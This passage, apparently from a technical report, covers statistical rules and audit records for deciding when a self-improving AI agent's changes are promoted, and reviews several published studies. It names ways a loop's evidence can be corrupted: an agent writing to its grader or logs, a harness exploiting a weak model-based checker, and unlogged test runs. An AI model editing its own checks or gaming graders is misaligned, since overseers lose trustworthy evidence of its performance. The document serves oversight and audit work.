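The size of the acceptance set largely determines how strict the owner can be without rejecting too many real improvements. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 candidates improve the coding agent by 3.5 points, the other 900 leave its overall performance unchanged, and each candidate's results differ from the incumbent's on 10% of tasks. The next table shows approximate outcomes at three levels of strictness, ignoring adaptation.

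| Chance that a worthless candidate passes | False promotions | Real improvements promoted, 500 tasks | Real improvements promoted, 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in a single paired test | 45 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.05%, as in a 5% budget over 100 comparisons | 0.5 | 21 | 95 |
| 1 in 1.9 million, as in REUSE at round 10 after two promotions | almost none | fewer than 1 | 54 |

With 500 tasks, lowering the threshold from 5% to 0.05% avoids about 45 false promotions but misses 59 more real improvements. This is worthwhile only if a false promotion does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a missed improvement. With 2,000 tasks, the same change misses only five more real improvements, so the stricter rule is better unless false promotions are nearly harmless.

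A paired test or PACE is a reasonable choice for an agent with a few hundred protected tasks and changes that are easy to undo, such as new lines in an instruction file. The owner should expect some false promotions, keep old versions, and occasionally check the accumulated gain on fresh tasks. TRUST suits similar cases if the owner can accept small losses and sets the tolerance to allow them. When engineers need to see scores during the search, the Ladder or the reusable holdout can provide them, but the owner should then use a separate set to decide promotions.

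REUSE makes more sense when there are thousands of tasks and changes are hard to reverse. The owner can make its budget last by combining several small edits before each test. Suppose one edit gains 1 point and changes the outcome on 5% of 2,000 tasks. In REUSE's first round, an edit that changes that many outcomes has to gain about 1.7 points to have an 80% chance of passing. Five such edits together might gain 5 points and change the outcome on 20% of tasks, and they would then need to gain only about 3.3 points for the same chance. But a harmful edit can pass along with four good ones, so the owner should first test each edit separately on development data.

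Long runs eventually exhaust any fixed set. When REUSE requires 94 wins out of 100 disagreements, the set is no longer useful for ordinary improvements, and the owner should replace it. Owners can also save a fresh set for the few changes they could not undo, such as giving the agent permission to deploy its own code. If no earlier result on that set has influenced the candidate, a single paired test is valid again, and the owner can set its error level based on how much harm a mistake would do.

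## Auditing a record of promotions

The guarantees of REUSE and PACE hold only if the loop followed the stated rule, on tasks the proposer never saw. Someone who judges a claimed improvement later, such as a customer, a regulator or a paper's reviewer, usually didn't see the loop run. They have to rely on records, which need to include more than a list of successful promotions.

### Six questions and the records that answer them

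Suppose the coding agent's owner reports that 40 promotions have raised its success rate from 60% to 68%. An auditor can work through the questions below in order. The order matters because a count of test runs is weak evidence if the agent could edit the counter.

| Question | Record that answers it | Finding that would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| What could the loop change? | The list of permissions, and a comparison of the first and last versions' files | The agent could write to the grader or the logs |
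| Who held the tasks and the grader? | Hashes of the task files, and the test machine's access log | The proposer's account opened a protected file |
| How often did anyone query the acceptance set? | The test machine's own count of runs | More runs than logged decisions |
| What did each query return? | A copy of every message sent back to the loop | Scores, in a loop whose rule assumes decisions only |
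| Which rule applied, and when did the owner fix it? | A dated copy that an outsider received before the first test, plus the wins and losses behind each decision | A threshold that moved after a near miss |
| Did the owner use the reporting set once, on a frozen version? | The hash of the tested version and the time of the test | A second run, or a later change to the version |

The first record should also cover changes that people made. In the robotics study where the agent learned to stop on the surface of a sphere, Chen and colleagues report that people repaired the harness about twice for every skill change the loop accepted. A log of only the loop's own changes would leave out most of these changes.

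For the third question, the auditor compares the promotion log with the test machine's own count of runs. If the log lists 100 decisions and the machine recorded 130 runs, someone has to explain the other 30. They may be crashed tests or candidates that the owner tested but left out of the log. With a 5% error budget shared equally over 100 comparisons, a candidate must win 67 of 100 disagreements to pass. Over 1,000 comparisons, it must win 70. An owner who tested 1,000 candidates and logged only 100 could therefore present 67 wins as a pass.

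An agent may still change during the reporting test after its files are frozen, because it can save notes and use them on later tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* calls for researchers to state explicitly what they reset before each new task.

### A sealed test that decides which gains count

*Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026) describes a loop that improves the harness around a fixed model. In each of up to 20 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the model's failed attempts and writes three or four patches, which the loop tries on training tasks. The researchers then compare the best harness with the original on a sealed test, and report gains of 9 to 15.5 percentage points in six of seven task domains.

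Patches may alter prompts, background knowledge, control code and settings. The system rejects any patch that changes the measuring code and stores every candidate in a version history. This history is a good record of the patches, but Claude also launches the scoring runs and advances the rounds, so an auditor would need a list of Claude's permissions as well.

The researchers withheld the sealed tasks from Claude but left mechanical enforcement to future work, so the seal depended on everyone following the procedure. This doesn't suggest that Claude read the tasks, but readers can't rule it out from the published design. Each domain also uses the same grader for training and sealed tasks. In a mathematics domain and a web-research domain, that grader is a model, so any bias the harness learned to exploit could also raise its sealed score. The researchers acknowledge that a harness that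 exploits a weak checker would still get credit.

The loop has no separate acceptance set. It selects among up to 80 candidates per domain using the same training tasks whose transcripts Claude reads. The training scores are therefore development scores, and the evidence for improvement comes from the sealed test.

The researchers describe that test as scored once, which is true of the chosen harness but not of every sealed set. On AppWorld, a set of app-use tasks, they tried several patches on the sealed tasks with three models. On GDPval, they report a sealed gain of 11.5 points for a second harness, compared with 9.2 for the one selected in training. They kept the selected harness despite its lower score, which suggests that they followed their plan. A dated log of the sealed runs would show whether the extra runs came after the choice.

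During the search, a patch only has to score higher on average than the original harness, over three attempts at each training task. To be "credited", the final gain has to exceed 1.96 standard errors in a paired test on the sealed tasks. The sealed test therefore decides whether the gain from the patch selected in training counts, although the introduction describes the test as "withheld from all decisions". This makes the sealed set an acceptance set with one official query, and the paper also reports the result of that query as its final score.

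This only slightly weakens the claim that the loop helps. A worthless harness has about a 2.5% chance of earning credit if no earlier sealed result shaped it. Across seven domains, the chance of at least one false credit is at most about 16%, so luck can't plausibly explain all six credits. It might explain the weakest, which has a p-value of 0.033.

The sizes of the gains are less certain, because the headline range includes only gains that passed. In the seventh domain, SWE-bench, the harness gained 5.1 points on 26 sealed tasks, or 0.78 standard errors. One standard error is about 6.5 points, so only a measured gain of at least 12.8 points would have passed. If the true gain were 5.1 points, the harness would pass about 12% of the time, and the reported gain would then be at least 2.5 times the true one.

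The share of the training gain that survived has the same problem. The paper gives a range of 86% to 147% for the six credited domains. SWE-bench, the seventh, gained 13.9 points in training, and only 37% of that survived. The researchers attribute this to noise on 26 tasks, which is reasonable, and they openly report the result as preliminary. But someone who reads only the abstract would see seven domains mentioned and a range that covers six. Reporting every domain's gain with a margin of error, whether or not it passed, would fix this. The researchers could also measure the credited gains again on another untouched set.

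The standard errors may also be too small. On AppWorld, the gain of 15.5 points on 168 tasks is 6.44 standard errors, so one standard error is about 2.4 points. But the original harness's score moved by about 9 points when the researchers reran it there. If that rerun was comparable to the sealed test, the standard error leaves out much of the variation between runs, and the gain is less certain than it looks.

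There is fairly good evidence that the version was frozen, since the model's weights never changed and the final harness is a fixed entry in the version history. The original harness, used for comparison, is deliberately minimal. It solves about 36% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, whereas the model's developer reports 59.3% with a different harness and more computing power. The experiment therefore shows that the loop can improve a bare harness, but not that the result beats one that engineers have already tuned.

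Each patch in the record signals when it runs, a feature worth copying. On Terminal-Bench, four of ten candidate changes scored higher than the original, but one of those four had never been triggered. The score alone wouldn't have revealed that its apparent gain was noise.

### Regimes and AgentEvolver

Nakajima (2026), in *Regimes*, built a loop that repairs an agent which answers questions about long chat histories. Each run uses 50 questions for development and another 100 to decide promotions. The system appends every diagnosis, proposed repair, test outcome and decision to a log, so an auditor can count how often the held-out questions were consulted. Nakajima identifies the five main runs by the number used to draw their questions:

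| Run | Candidates written | Tested on held-out questions | Promoted | Final gain on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 points |
| 11 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 6 points |
| 23 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 points |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 10 points |
| 101 | 14 | 7 | 6 | 1 point |

The held-out test rejected 2 of the 16 candidates that reached it, while the checks on development questions rejected 27. These counts contradict the statement in the paper's abstract that the held-out test rejected many overfitted candidates.

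The counts also help an auditor weigh the gains. Run 5 has the largest gain, but the same 100 questions were used to decide four promotions and then to compute the final score. In runs 7 and 23, the held-out questions were used on only one candidate each, so the results are closer to clean tests. The gain in run 7 has a p-value of 0.039, and the gain in run 23 isn't statistically significant. No run had a separate reporting set, and Nakajima proposes adding one.

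The default rule promoted any candidate that didn't lower the held-out score. In run 101, five changes to the agent's prompt gained 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 points, each measured against the version before it, yet the final version was only 1 point better than the original. The code allows a stricter threshold of 2 points, which three of the five would have failed, including the first. It's impossible to tell from the log how a stricter run would have ended, because rejecting the first change would have altered everything after it.

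Replay has a similar limit. It repeats a run exactly by using the models' stored responses instead of calling the models again. This confirms that the recorded decisions follow from those responses, but fresh calls might give different answers. Outsiders can recalculate the statistics from the published result for each question, but to replay a run they would have to ask for the stored responses, which weren't published with the code. For two earlier runs, the system saved only the average gain, so nobody can check whether those gains were significant.

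*AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that revises its own tools, instructions and other components while it works on a task, then judges whether to keep each revision. The system saves every version and checks that the test calls the agent cites took place. The check catches invented results, but not easy tests or unfair comparisons, because the agent chooses the tests and what to compare.

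The record can still expose failures. In one project, the agent withdrew a revision after finding that the new instructions had never reached the running version. In another, called Signal Foundry, it searched for investment strategies and produced 40 formal versions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing enforced the isolation of Signal Foundry's final evaluation data, but the selected strategy still failed to show the required advantage. A leak would normally make a strategy look better, so the lack of enforcement casts little doubt on that failure, though it would have been a serious reason to doubt a success.

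Their main numerical result is harder to audit. The team reports that the agent solved 600 of 731 tasks on SWE-bench Pro with self-revision and 578 without it, but the results for individual tasks were not available for the paper's analysis. Self-revision could have gained 41 tasks and lost 19, which would be strong evidence, or gained 111 and lost 89, which chance could easily produce. OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. If that is right, some of the passes came from faulty tasks, because both versions solved more than 70% of the tasks.

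### What published studies report

Chen and colleagues measured how often researchers publish the evidence that such an audit needs. They screened 173 papers, read 124 in full and found 114 that report building and testing an improvement loop. Of these, 90 describe their own system as recursively self-improving. For each paper, the team recorded 30 items, such as who graded the final test, and noted the passages that supported each entry.

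Of the 90 studies, 60% tested the final system on tasks not used for selection, but only 20 (22%) ran the whole loop at least twice and audited the results. Another 66 reported a single run or didn't state the number. Testing one finished agent several times can't replace repeated runs, because it measures noise in the test and doesn't show whether the loop would produce an equally good agent again. Nakajima's five runs of the same method gained between 1 and 10 points, so a conclusion drawn from a single run would have depended heavily on which run it was.

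The 60% is probably too high because of how the researchers coded the papers. An AI assistant read every paper and proposed all the original entries. A person then coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the assistant's answers. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 entries. A third reader settled each disagreement without knowing which answer came from whom, and sided with the person 174 times.

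The assistant overcounted tests of the final system. Among the sampled studies that remained eligible, it credited 66% with a test on tasks unused for selection, but the final figure was 41%. It undercounted some other items, such as audits across rounds, which it found in 24% of these studies, compared with a final figure of 45%. The researchers tightened their rules and had the assistant recode the affected items, but no person checked most entries outside the sample. Among the studies outside the sample, 64% are still credited with a test on unused tasks.

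Of the 22 sampled studies that call their own system recursively self-improving, ten (45%) tested on unused tasks and three (14%) audited at least two reruns. With so few studies, the true share that tested on unused tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 65%, so the sample can't precisely replace the 60% figure. It does support the finding that repeated runs are rarer than clean final tests. The owner of a loop can check a model judge the same way, by having people grade a random sample without seeing the model's verdicts.

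Only 10 of the 90 studies also report development and audit scores for the same rounds, which would reveal overfitting. Where comparisons exist, the gap can be large. The Mendel Gödel Machine's accuracy rose 42.4 points, from 50.8% to 93.2%, on the 60 tasks that guided its evolution, but only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain different kinds of task, so overfitting isn't the only possible explanation, but the smaller numbers are a better guide to what a user would gain.

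The census covers only what researchers reported, and some may have run checks they left out. An unreported check doesn't help someone judging a claim from the paper alone. A missing answer to one of the six questions should lower confidence in the result, but it isn't evidence that the system failed to improve.

### When the developer keeps the record

A company that decides whether its own new model replaces the old one may hold the tasks, the grader, the promotion rule and all the logs. Outsiders then see only what the company lets them see. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic could both redact METR's published reviews, though METR was not deciding in either review whether to promote a model. An evaluator with wide access to a company's records may still have no say in what the company deploys.

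Developers have good reasons to handle most promotions themselves. A developer knows its system, can rerun a failed test at once, and can restore the old version if users complain. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices on a single incident. If each of the coding agent's 40 promotions needed a visit of that length, the visits alone would take 240 days. Outsiders who can block a change may also be too cautious, since they will probably be blamed for a harmful promotion but not for rejecting an improvement. Giving more people access to the tasks also makes a leak more likely.

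The main argument against letting a developer audit its own promotions is that it benefits from each one and also controls the evidence for it. It can loosen a threshold after a system narrowly misses it or leave failed runs out of the log, perhaps without thinking of either as cheating. A careful internal team can prevent this, but a customer can't tell its records from a careless team's. Using an outside evaluator doesn't completely solve the problem, because one who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, as METR acknowledged.

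The developer can make its record credible without giving up every decision. It can deposit the acceptance rule and the task hashes with an outsider before the first test, and send that outsider a signed entry each time the test machine runs. The outsider can then count the queries and check the dates without seeing the tasks or the model's weights. This works only if the developer can't run the protected tasks on another machine, so for the final result it is safer for the outsider to hold the reporting set and run the test. An outside veto makes most sense for the few changes that are hard to reverse, such as letting the coding agent deploy its own code, because an audit afterward would come too late to prevent the harm.
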